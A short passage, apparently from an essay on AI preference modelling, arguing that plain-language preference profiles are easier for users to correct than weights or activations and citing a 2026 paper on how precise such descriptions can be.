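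Ana could correct the mistake in one sentence if she read it in a written profile, but she couldn't see it in a list of six weights or a shift in activations. Readable descriptions can also be nearly as precise. *From Weights to Words* (2026) described dimensions of preference in ordinary language and found that these descriptions captured a large share of the variance captured by the same number of principal components.
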